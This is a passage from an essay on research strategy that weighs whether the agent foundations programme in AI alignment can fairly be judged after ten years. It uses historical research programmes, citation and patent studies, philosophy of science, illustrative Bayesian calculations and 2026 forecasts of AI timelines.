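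A sign that sorts all five cases correctly is suspiciously accurate. Anyone who reconstructs a verdict from 1958 already knows about turbo codes, and will tend to notice the evidence that pointed the right way. With so few cases, the sign may also have sorted them correctly by luck.

### Which signs would have helped

A judge who insisted on a working application would have rejected information theory. They would also have rejected computability theory, because the stored-program designs linked to Turing's ideas were still on paper in 1946. But they might have approved of catastrophe theory for its success in optics.

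Popularity is a worse guide. Catastrophe theory was the most fashionable of the five, while few people had cited Turing's paper by 1945 and Pearl's ideas had hardly spread beyond their inventors by 1991. Information theory deserved its popularity, though many of its admirers had no use for its theorems.

All five older programmes made internal progress, so internal progress does not distinguish the successes from the failures. It was most misleading in Hilbert's case, where partial results kept appearing and the main proof always seemed close. Turing and Shannon published their main proofs at the start, and Pearl soon proved that his method gave correct answers on trees. A better test therefore seems to be whether a programme has already answered a central question in a form that others can check. Thom had done that too, but his theorem is about mathematical functions. To apply it to dogs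 and prisons, Zeeman had to assume that they behave like a ball in a landscape, which nobody had established.

Outsiders needed something from each of the five programmes, so what they took is more informative than whether they took anything. Gödel needed Hilbert's exact notion of a formal proof, which outlasted the plan to prove consistency. Physicists needed Thom's theorem, which kept its value in physics. In these cases, what outsiders took was a good guide to which part of a programme would last, but not to whether the founders would get what they wanted.

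There is some statistical evidence that early adoption matters. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a program to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a given paper, based on the paper's subject, its citation rate and the subjects of the papers that cited it. With two years of citations, its predictions were correct for 84% of papers. That figure overstates the program's skill, because only 18% of research articles from 1995 received a clinical citation within twenty years, so always predicting "no" would have been correct for 82% of them. Its ability to rank papers is a better measure. Given one paper that received a clinical citation and one that did not, the program ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Its predictions stopped improving about seven years after publication.

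The same data give reason for caution, because no clinical article had cited any of the four 1984 papers that led to the 2017 Nobel Prize for work on the body's daily rhythms.

A precise target also helps because it makes a verdict possible, though the verdict may be unfavourable. Gödel could prove that Hilbert's target was out of reach because it was precise, and engineers could measure how far they were from Shannon's for the same reason. The social applications of catastrophe theory had no such target, and people were still arguing about them decades later.

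Agent foundations has exact targets for some of its problems, such as logical uncertainty, but not for its overall aim. In *Agent foundations*, Altair writes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Nobody can therefore measure how much work remains, whereas an engineer in 1958 could do so for information theory. The programme had seen very little adoption by 2024. If the older cases are any guide, the Google paper of 2025 suggests that reflective oracles are among the parts most likely to last, though it doesn't settle whether they would help make AI safe.

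### Why a list of successes overstates the odds

People remember Turing and Shannon because they succeeded. Some invented numbers show how much this can distort an estimate.

Suppose that 10 of 100 foundational programmes succeed, and that historians write about 9 of the successes and 3 of the 90 failures. Readers of these histories know of 12 programmes, 9 of which succeeded, so they put the chance of success at 75% when it is 10%.

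Now suppose that 4 of the 10 successes and 85 of the 90 failures had no application at year ten. Only 4 of these 89 programmes will succeed, so a programme with no application at year ten has a 4.5% chance of success, less than half the 10% chance for all programmes. This is true even though 40% of successful programmes had no application at that age, as a defender can truthfully point out.

Other evidence can raise the estimate again. If outsiders needed the ideas of 3 of those 4 programmes and 17 of the 85, the estimate for a programme that has no application but whose ideas outsiders need is 3 in 20, or 15%.

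Adding Hilbert's programme and catastrophe theory to the list corrects the bias only slightly, because both are famous failures that left good mathematics behind, and programmes that failed and left nothing are much harder to find.

An anonymous commenter on Altair's post made the same objection, writing that most pure mathematics will never have a practical use and that people hear only about the exceptions. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments fail too, and that a success rate doesn't measure how much the successes are worth. Aysja argued that a very large share of scientific progress consists of ideas that began as philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Turing machines and information theory. The first commenter answered that failed experiments are how scientists find out that they are wrong. Altair says he cannot think of a relevant experiment, so he lacks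 this way of finding out.

A 4.5% chance can be well worth taking, so aysja is right in one respect. But this argument rests on the stakes, and it would be almost as strong without the example of Turing. The other commenter's point about experiments is too strong for mathematics, where a proof can also show that an idea is wrong, as Gödel's did. The point is fair for definitions, because a theorem cannot show that a definition of "agent" describes anything people will build.

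### Following papers from the start

Choosing cases when they begin and then following them would avoid the selection problem. Nobody seems to have done this for whole research programmes, but several studies have done something similar for single papers.

The best-designed study is from medicine. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) followed 101 articles, published in six leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had reached a randomised trial, and 19 had a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed use, and doctors had used only one of those extensively. Findings that nobody had tested in humans within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to be tested later. A ten-year review would therefore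 have been fairly informative here, though theorems, unlike drugs, don't have to pass through trials.

Other researchers have looked for "sleeping beauties", papers that people ignore for years and then cite heavily. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, argue that these are very rare. They found 60 among the 450,000 papers in a citation index for 1980, or 1.3 in every 10,000. They counted a paper if it had at most one citation in its first three years but, by 2000, had at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal.

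*Better Late Than Never*, the full study behind that figure by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, found that only about 3% of the papers cited by 2000 had waited more than ten years for their first citation. This implies that about nine in ten of the papers uncited after a decade were still uncited in 2000. Mathematics papers took longer to be cited than those in other fields, and about a third received no citations in 21 years.

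In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied 22 million papers and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. To score each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For every year in between, they divided the paper's shortfall from the line by that year's citations (or by one if there were none), then added up the results. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. One that nobody cites until its tenth year, when it receives 20 citations, scores 90. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which came into wide use only around 2002, scores 3,978.

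The scores vary continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. Mathematics is among the fields that produce the most extreme cases. About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers get at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields, so late recognition usually comes from researchers elsewhere who find a use for the work.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Ke and colleagues showed that late recognition has no sharp boundary, but they did not show that it is common, and they left out the roughly 13 million uncited papers in their database. Glänzel and colleagues followed papers for only 21 years, so they missed any that were recognised later.

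Citations by other researchers don't show that work has been applied, so some studies look at patents instead. In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced chains of citations from papers to patents. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Jones's business school, 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through such a chain. Payoffs can take a couple of decades, and patents cite mathematics directly less than any other field. The 80% figure is generous because a chain may pass through several papers, and any link may be a passing mention.

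The direct figures are much lower. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025) covers 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2022. About 4% of the AI papers led to patents and 18% to software repositories. The typical lag was 10 to 15 years for patents, and about five for repositories in computer vision and language processing.

Patents cite 16% of the 389 sleeping beauties in physics covered by *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), compared with about 4% of papers in general. The first citing patent came 13.7 years after publication on average. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) gives a median of 14 years for another 99 late-recognised papers, with a range from 0 to 41. The wait can be longer in medicine, where *Identifying translational science within the triangle of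 biomedicine* gives a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in humans, in cases where there was one.

Ten years without an application is normal among papers that eventually had one, but the averages for sleeping beauties and for medicine leave out every paper that never had one. A defender of agent foundations who used these lags to argue that such a wait is normal in general would repeat the mistake in the invented example.

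These data don't give a success rate for whole programmes, because a programme can succeed even if most of its papers lead nowhere, and a good paper can remain useful after its programme fails. Patents are also a poor measure of a safety theory, whose main benefit might be to persuade engineers not to build something. The data do support a low starting estimate of the chance that any single piece of theory will succeed, and some scepticism about work that outsiders have ignored for a decade.

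### Problems that engineers already had

Shannon and Pearl worked on problems that engineers already had. Noise was corrupting messages on real lines, and builders of expert systems were getting bad advice from their own rules. Both men could therefore find people who would notice if the theory missed the point. The medical study suggests that such contact matters, since findings reached human studies about eight times faster when one of the authors worked in industry. (Companies may simply have been good at picking promising findings.)

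Computability theory is the exception among the successes, because no engineer needed it in 1936. Turing was trying to answer Hilbert's decision problem, and the "computer" in his paper is a person calculating by hand. Altair considers computability theory the closest parallel to agent foundations, but he wrongly writes that Turing had considerable experience with computers and wanted to understand computation in order to build better ones.

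The correction weakens Altair's comparison less than one might expect. Researchers today are at least as familiar with human decision-making as Turing was with human calculation. But Turing had an exact question to answer, set by other logicians, whereas the founders of agent foundations had to choose their own questions and are still arguing about how to state some of them.

Computation may also be unusually easy to define. The anonymous commenter suspects it is a one-off, and quotes an exchange about two groups trying to predict the planets, one looking for a simple law and the other insisting that nature is too messy. The first group wins, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that planets happen to obey simple laws. People looking for equally elegant equations for happiness, or the success of start-ups, might spend a long time on unjustified simplifications.

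Computability theory passed an early test when Church, Turing and Post started from different places and arrived at equivalent definitions of computability. Agent foundations has no comparable agreement about how to make decisions, since causal, evidential and functional decision theory still conflict on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

Much of the early work on agent foundations treats an agent's beliefs about the world, its goal and its rule for choosing actions as parts that a theorist can study separately. The AI systems that came later are trained neural networks, which do not divide so neatly into these parts. Nobody can remove a network's way of making decisions and attach it to a different model of the world. Soares himself, in a passage the commenter quotes, expected the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code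 mess" with no separate goal.

Altair answers that agency is "substrate-independent", meaning it does not depend on what the agent is made of. Theorems about computation hold for relays, microchips and people with pencils, and a theorem about agents should likewise hold for anything that pursues goals capably enough, including a neural network.

Information theory supports this argument well. Shannon's limit applies to turbo codes, which nobody had imagined in 1948, because his proof covers every possible code. But engineers could also check whether a particular channel, such as a deep-space link, met the theorem's assumptions.

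Defenders of agent foundations need a similar check for AI systems, but they do not have one for logical induction, their best result. Its guarantees concern the long run, so no finite record of a system's answers can show whether the system meets the criterion.

Altair wrote in August 2025 that he could not usefully experiment on existing AI models because they do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand, and that powerful agents would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. The commenter objected that humans and current models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others. A theory that distinguishes these ways would be useful now, and one that explains neither humans nor current models may also fail to explain the first dangerous AI system.

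This objection is hard to answer. An ideal theory might describe a superintelligence that had removed all its inconsistencies, but people would have to make its less consistent predecessors safe first. The Google researchers who adopted reflective oracles evidently disagree with Altair about current systems, since they offer their idealised agents as a model of the AI that people already use.

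## Whether ten years is unfairly short

A defender of agent foundations can accept the whole ten-year review and still object that it came too early. In the 1970s philosophers of science debated the more general question of how long researchers may reasonably persist with a programme that is doing badly. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, had a theory of when a programme is doing badly but refused to specify a number of years.

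### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing time limit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos thought research programmes should be judged, rather than single theories. A research programme is a sequence of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers may change the auxiliary assumptions around the core. For example, if a planet strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for another body that might be pulling on it.

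Any doctrine could survive for ever in this way, so Lakatos asked whether the changes led to anything new. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predicted, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if it stops making new predictions or they keep failing. Newton's programme was progressive, for example, when Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict the return of a comet. Lakatos argued that Marxism was degenerating because its bold early predictions were wrong and Marxists explained each failure afterwards.

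Halley's comet also shows why a fixed time limit is awkward. Halley published his prediction in 1705 and the comet came back in 1758, so anyone who checked after ten years would have learned nothing. Lakatos insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, so a bad verdict applies only to its present state. He even defended Niels Bohr for continuing to work on a model of the atom whose central assumptions contradicted each other. By that standard, functional decision theory's lack of an account of counterfactuals does not justify abandoning the theory.

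Agent foundations does not predict observable events such as the return of a comet, so judging it requires a mathematical equivalent of a successful new prediction. A reasonable one is a definition that solves problems it was not designed to solve. Logical induction met this standard in 2016, when a criterion designed to secure two properties turned out to guarantee ten more. Little of comparable importance followed until 2025, when the Google team found a use for reflective oracles. A follower of Lakatos could therefore have judged the programme to be degenerating in 2024 and withdrawn that judgment a year later.

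Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, argued in "Consolations for the Specialist" (in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) that such a standard was empty. Without a time limit, a programme that has been declining for thirty years may always be about to recover, so the standard never gives anyone a reason to abandon it. But any limit would be arbitrary, because someone allowed to wait ten years can ask why they may not wait eleven.

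Lakatos answered in a later essay that he was offering a way to score research programmes, not rules for what researchers must do next. He thought it could be rational to stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as one admitted how badly it was doing and how risky it was to continue. He added that journals should reject papers by researchers who persist in this way, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them.

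Feyerabend was right that this reply leaves every individual free to carry on, but it doesn't allow a defender to describe a bad decade as a good one, and it allows others to stop funding the work. MIRI has been fairly honest, publicly admitting both that its 2017 project failed and that it had lost hope in agent foundations. But the 2014 agenda never specified what would count as failure, so the programme's supporters and critics can judge its record differently in good faith.

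Some readers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, have taken Lakatos to mean that nobody should give up a programme until a better one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this reading, because Lakatos seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without another theory of where capitalism is heading. If that is right, a funder can drop agent foundations without first finding another theory of ideal agents.

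### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos and Feyerabend had tended to treat as one. He argued that one should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue a theory because it is solving problems quickly, even if it has solved few so far. Galileo's mechanics at first explained much less than Aristotle's physics did, but people already had good reason to work on it, though not yet to believe it.

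A funder can use parts of both answers. Following Lakatos, it can make grants on the condition that researchers state in advance what would count against their programme and report it when it happens. Laudan's rate of progress helps more with choosing between applicants, because it does not require anyone to guess when a programme will finish. On that measure agent foundations looked poor in 2024, when its two best results were eight and nine years old.

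Neither philosopher was thinking about funders with a practical aim, though. Laudan counts solved problems, whereas someone paying for AI safety wants to know whether the solutions would make AI safer. Slow progress may also mean only that few people are working on the subject. MIRI moved effort elsewhere from 2017, so its own decision caused part of the slowdown.

### The argument from effort

It seems harsh to judge agent foundations after ten years, because so little work has gone into it. If a team of five worked on it throughout its first decade, they did fifty researcher-years of work, which a field with 500 researchers would do in about five weeks. MIRI spent less than $39 million on all its work from 2019 to 2023. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs about €1.2 billion a year, so the same money would run it for under a fortnight.

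But the successful theories produced their central results with little work. Shannon spent at most eight researcher-years on information theory before he published it, since he began in 1940 and had other duties. Turing wrote his paper alone. Agent foundations has also produced a major result with similarly little effort. "Logical Induction" appeared less than two years after the agenda and has five authors, so it took at most about ten researcher-years. Other programmes failed despite a lot of effort. Some of the best logicians in the world worked on Hilbert's programme, and catastrophe theory had many enthusiasts.

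Shannon proved his theorem on his own, but it took many engineers, several companies and NASA to build codes that came near his limit. A small team therefore has a good excuse for having no application after ten years, but a weaker one for not having worked out what its central question is.

Critics can also turn the argument round. If the subject were promising, more researchers would presumably have joined, so the small size of the field is itself evidence against it. Dewey made this point in 2017. He thought that MIRI's position outside universities and its unacademic style explained only part of the indifference, for three reasons:

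- The outside reviewers had understood the papers, and some had praised parts of them. If style or prejudice had driven their opinions, he would have expected cruder and more uniformly dismissive reviews.
- He had spent much longer talking to Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers. They were strong researchers who already cared about alignment, so they were not put off by the subject, and they were still unenthusiastic. This was probably his most important piece of evidence.
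- Other topics that MIRI had promoted did attract academics. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, made value alignment a central theme of his work, and researchers at his centre published papers on corrigibility.

The last reason is the most persuasive because it comes close to a controlled comparison. The same institute proposed both sets of topics, with the same reputation and much the same style, and outsiders took up only one. The comparison is imperfect because corrigibility is easier to connect with ordinary machine learning, and academics may prefer work they can publish quickly. Dewey also believed that philosophers had neglected MIRI's decision theory for bad reasons, so he knew that specialists can overlook good work.

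Funding also complicates the inference. Dewey understood in 2017 that MIRI could have expanded its agent foundations work with more money. Some of the shortage of researchers therefore resulted from funders' decisions, and a funder who cites the shortage as evidence is partly citing their own earlier judgement. Neglect is also a reason to fund a subject, since one more researcher makes a larger difference there. In Dewey's view, the lack of interest therefore made the programme less likely to succeed but made a little support for it more valuable.

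### A programme that expected to take a century

Geometric complexity theory is a useful test of how long to wait before judging a programme. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed it in 2001 as a way to prove that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems, such as Cook's true-or-false formulas, a computer can quickly check an answer but has no fast way to find one. Mulmuley reportedly expected the programme to take about a hundred years.

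Its first target was a question about two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix, a square of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can work out determinants quickly, but the best known method for the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

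A shortcut would be to rewrite the permanent as the determinant of a somewhat larger matrix. In the 2 × 2 case it is enough to replace *b* with −*b*. A 3 × 3 permanent already needs a 7 × 7 determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured, in effect, that the required size *m* grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so that the shortcut is useless. Mulmuley and Sohoni proposed to prove this by comparing symmetries, roughly as follows:

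1. Think of every formula as a point in a large space. The formulas that one can make from the *m* × *m* determinant by mixing its variables form a shape in this space, and so do those that one can make from the permanent.
2. If the permanent is a determinant of size *m*, its shape lies inside the determinant's.
3. Each shape has symmetries, which sort the functions on it into types. One can count how often each type occurs.
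4. When one shape lies inside another, no type can occur more often on the inner shape than on the outer one. A single type that breaks this rule, called an obstruction, therefore proves that size *m* is too small.

The simplest obstruction would be a type that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant. In *No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory*, Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova (2016) proved that no such types exist once *m* is larger than a certain power of *n*, which is where the programme needed them. Bürgisser called the result "devastating" in a note added to his *Permanent versus determinant, obstructions, and Kronecker coefficients* (2015). He also pointed out that the theorem did not rule out another kind of obstruction, a type that occurs on both shapes but more often on the permanent's.

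Someone judging the programme at year ten, in 2011, would have found an exact target and a detailed plan, but no prospect of a proof soon. Mathematicians could then show only that *m* grows at least in proportion to *n*<sup>2</sup>. They still could not show more in August 2026, according to a commenter on *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

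On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture found by one of its AI models, and OpenAI published another proof the same day. Anthropic's result implies that *m* is at least about *n* to the power (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, leaving out a constant in the exponent. That exponent grows very slowly but without limit, so *m* eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

Aaronson observes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that geometric complexity theory had targeted this very question, and that neither proof uses the theory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof contains essentially no algebraic geometry. One of its main steps is a diagonal argument, the method Turing used ninety years earlier. Fortnow could not say what the result means for the future of Mulmuley's programme.

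The programme has not reached its final goal, and experts disagree about how far away it is. Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from people or from machines. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), feels that a proof "is not far". OpenAI had just proved a limit on how fast computers can multiply matrices, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Even if he is right, the proof may not draw on geometric complexity theory at all.

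Anyone who supported the programme to find out whether the permanent is hard got the answer in year 25, from other people using other methods. Mulmuley's estimate of a century may have been fair for his own route at the speed of human research, but a patient funder also has to consider whether someone else will get there first, which such an estimate can't cover. Because the target was exact, it was at least obvious when someone had reached it. Agent foundations has no exact overall target, so if another approach made AI safe, people might not agree that it had.

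AI also weakens the argument that agent foundations has had too little effort. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates that finding all ten results took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices. If agent foundations lacked only researcher-years, they would now be cheap to buy. But mathematicians had already stated those ten problems exactly, and a computer could check the proofs. Much of the work in agent foundations is deciding what the problem is, and a proof checker cannot test whether a definition of "agent" or "corrigible" is the right one.

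### How far year ten should move a judge

Bayes' rule shows how much a poor ten-year record should lower a programme's estimated chance of success. The calculation uses the chance of success estimated before seeing the record, the share of eventual successes that have such a record, and the share of eventual failures that do. Nobody has measured these for foundational research programmes, so the figures here are only illustrative.

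Suppose that 10% of programmes eventually succeed. By year ten, 60% of the future successes have no application, and neither do 95% of the future failures. The chance that a programme without an application will succeed is then

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.915 = 6.6%.

The estimate falls by about a third, from 10% to 6.6%. (The earlier example, in which 40% of successes had no application at that age, gave 4.5%.) A fall of a third should change the decision of someone who was nearly undecided, but someone who thought a 10% chance well worth funding will probably think the same of 6.6%.

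A lack of internal progress is much worse news. If it affects 10% of future successes and 60% of future failures, the chance of success falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.01 / 0.55 = 1.8%.

Agent foundations has made internal progress but has no application, so neither figure fits it. To get one that does, assume also that a programme never has an application without internal progress. Out of 1,000 programmes, 100 will succeed and 900 will fail, and at year ten they divide like this:

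| Record at year ten | Future successes | Future failures | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal progress | 10 | 540 | 1.8% |
| Internal progress, no application | 50 | 315 | 13.7% |
| An application | 40 | 45 | 47% |

On these numbers, a programme like agent foundations has a better chance of success at year ten than it had at the start. Most programmes that fail have already shown no progress by then, and this outweighs the lack of an application. Ten years is therefore a short time in which to demand an application, but it is long enough to learn something from the mathematics.

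The result depends heavily on how strictly the judge defines progress. Hilbert's programme seemed to be making plenty of progress in the summer of 1930, and insiders can usually point to some. If 60% rather than 40% of the programmes that eventually fail could show progress that their own specialists accept, the middle row would contain 495 failures and the chance would be 9.2%, slightly below where it started. A judge should therefore learn very little from specialists' opinions, so it matters whether outsiders have needed the results.

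Using Dewey's 10% as the starting figure in this calculation would be a mistake, although the number is the same. He made that estimate three years into the programme, having seen how outsiders had received it, so the calculation would count some of that evidence twice. His estimate also assumed that the theory would mature, which is part of what a ten-year review is meant to predict.

The same calculation can account for the argument from effort. If small teams rarely produce applications within ten years, a larger share of the programmes that eventually succeed will lack one at year ten. Raising that share from 60% to 90% gives a programme without an application a 9.5% chance of success, so allowing for team size removes nearly all of the penalty for lacking one. Even if every eventual success lacked an application at year ten, the chance would be only 10.5%. Justifying a much higher estimate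 requires positive evidence, such as the Google team's need for reflective oracles.

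## Whether short AI timelines make slow payoffs worthless

Turbo codes were about as useful in 1993 as they would have been in 1963, because people still wanted to send data over noisy channels. But if a theory of safe AI is meant to change how people build the first AI systems that could escape human control, it has to be ready before they build them. The examples of Turing and Shannon suggest at most that agent foundations may succeed eventually, which is little help if the theory needs decades and people will build those systems within a few years.

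Nobody has a good estimate of how long the theory will take. Forecasters have published many estimates of when advanced AI might arrive, and some of the best-known ones moved to much earlier dates during 2026.

### Forecasts of the deadline

Most of these forecasts concern when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, since AI could then speed up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls such an AI a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario in 2025. In November 2026 all of them thought AI would probably reach this level in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts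 at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%. When they extended recent trends in several simple ways, they got dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. These calculations depend heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

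The same group has changed its mind often. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that at the end of December 2025 the group pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by spring the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought forward his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. In November, the group shortened its timelines sharply. The group was right to respond to evidence, but a funder who had opened and closed research programmes with each revision would have done a lot of damage for nothing.

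Others who follow the same evidence are less certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. Drugs still need clinical trials, for example, even if AI discovers them faster. On this view, the world would have longer to notice and correct mistakes, and agent foundations would have more time to develop its theory. But less would depend on that theory, because Kapoor and colleagues also regard alignment as just one of many defences against AI risk and want society's resilience to become the central one.

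People who in 2025 still expected a wait of about twenty years usually argued that AI research needs experiments and computing power as well as ideas, so automating the thinking would not speed up the rest. METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is some evidence against this argument but does not refute it, because that is far smaller than the runaway acceleration they doubted.

### A race between the theory and the deadline

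A simple model shows how much a short timeline should matter. Suppose that the theory has the same chance of maturing in every year until it does, and that the deadline likewise has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the yearly rates are *m* for the theory and *d* for the deadline, the probability that the theory comes first is

*m*/(*m* + *d*).

If the theory takes 25 years on average, *m* is 1/25, or 0.04. With a deadline 20 years off on average, *d* is 0.05, and the probability that the theory arrives before the deadline is 0.04/0.09, or 44%. With a deadline 3 years off on average, *d* is 0.333 and the probability falls to 11%. Someone who takes the November forecast literally, and treats a superhuman AI researcher as the deadline, might put the average at one year, which gives 4%.

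A project expected to take 25 years still has a real chance of finishing in three, because 25 years is only an average of outcomes ranging from a breakthrough within a year to a wait of a century. Early breakthroughs do happen, and "Logical Induction", for example, appeared less than two years after the agenda.

But the formula overstates the chances of a theory whose results have to come in order. Suppose researchers must first find the right definitions, which takes 12.5 years on average, and then prove the theorems that make them useful, which takes another 12.5. The average is still 25 years, but an early finish is less likely because it depends on both stages going quickly. The probability becomes the square of 0.08/(0.08 + *d*).

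| | Deadline 20 years off on average | Deadline 3 years off on average |
|---|---|---|
| Theory that takes 25 years in one step | 44% | 11% |
| Theory that takes 12.5 years for each of two steps | 38% | 3.7% |
| Project that takes 2 years | 91% | 60% |

The bottom row is included because a researcher's choice depends on the alternatives. A short deadline hurts the two-year project too, but much less. If both cost the same, a finished theory has to be worth about twice as much as a finished two-year project to be the better choice with the distant deadline. With the near deadline, it has to be worth 5.6 times as much if it takes one step, and 16 times as much if it takes two. Some defenders of agent foundations would readily claim that much for a theory that made superintelligence safe, but they would have to argue for it, and the claim is harder to defend when the alternatives are better.

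The model also assumes that a mature theory would certainly help. In 2017, Dewey estimated that a mature theory had only about a 10% chance of adding much, given the other alignment research under way. Multiplying this by 11% gives about 1%. People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether a 1% chance is worth funding, because that depends on the stakes and the alternatives.

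Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the theory's completion date is independent of the deadline, although the same AI progress that brings the deadline closer could speed up the research. If research went ten times as fast from the start, the 11% would rise to 55%. The second is that an unfinished theory is worthless, which some people deny.

### Acting under uncertainty about the date

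A theorist can assign probabilities to several timelines. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to the deadline that is 3 years off on average and a 20% chance to the one that is 20 years off. In the one-step version, the theory's overall chance is 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 44%, or about 17%. About half of this comes from the long timeline, although the short one is four times as likely. A theorist who thinks the deadline is probably close can therefore still reasonably plan for a later one.

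Some people reply that one should focus on short timelines anyway, because few others are prepared for them and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, examines this claim. Leverage here means how much good a strategy would do if a given timeline were right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The note compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

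Forethought finds that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. People who can do useful work immediately have the most leverage at the short end of this range, while funders have the most at the long end because it takes time to turn money into trained researchers and good projects. Work to improve a future in which AI does not take over has the most leverage on timelines longer than ten years.

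There is less reason to focus on the very short timeline because preventing an AI takeover would probably achieve less there. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because the more sudden transition on the 2027 timeline would make it easier for a few people to seize power. By that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as cutting it by 1.3–1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

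Many researchers could plausibly manage that, but agent foundations researchers probably could not. They are about four times as likely to finish on the long timeline as on the short one in the one-step model, and ten times as likely in the two-step model. This makes them an exception to the advice that direct work should aim at short timelines. Forethought itself says that strategies with slow payoffs are most valuable on long timelines.

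Forethought points out that some work of this kind suffers if it is delayed. Pausing agent foundations and restarting it only if the deadline turns out to be distant might fail, because the field has few researchers, and if they all leave, there may be nobody to teach the next ones. Keeping a small group going would guard against this and take few resources. The group need only be small, since a long timeline would also leave time to expand it.

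### Leaving the work unfinished for AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) defends slow research without assuming that timelines are long. Nesov expects AI systems to take over much of the research on alignment, and people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda would help people do this. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. It can therefore make sense to spend the years or months before the handover clarifying problems that people could not solve for decades. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which are less likely to be useful soon than research on interpreting or controlling current models.

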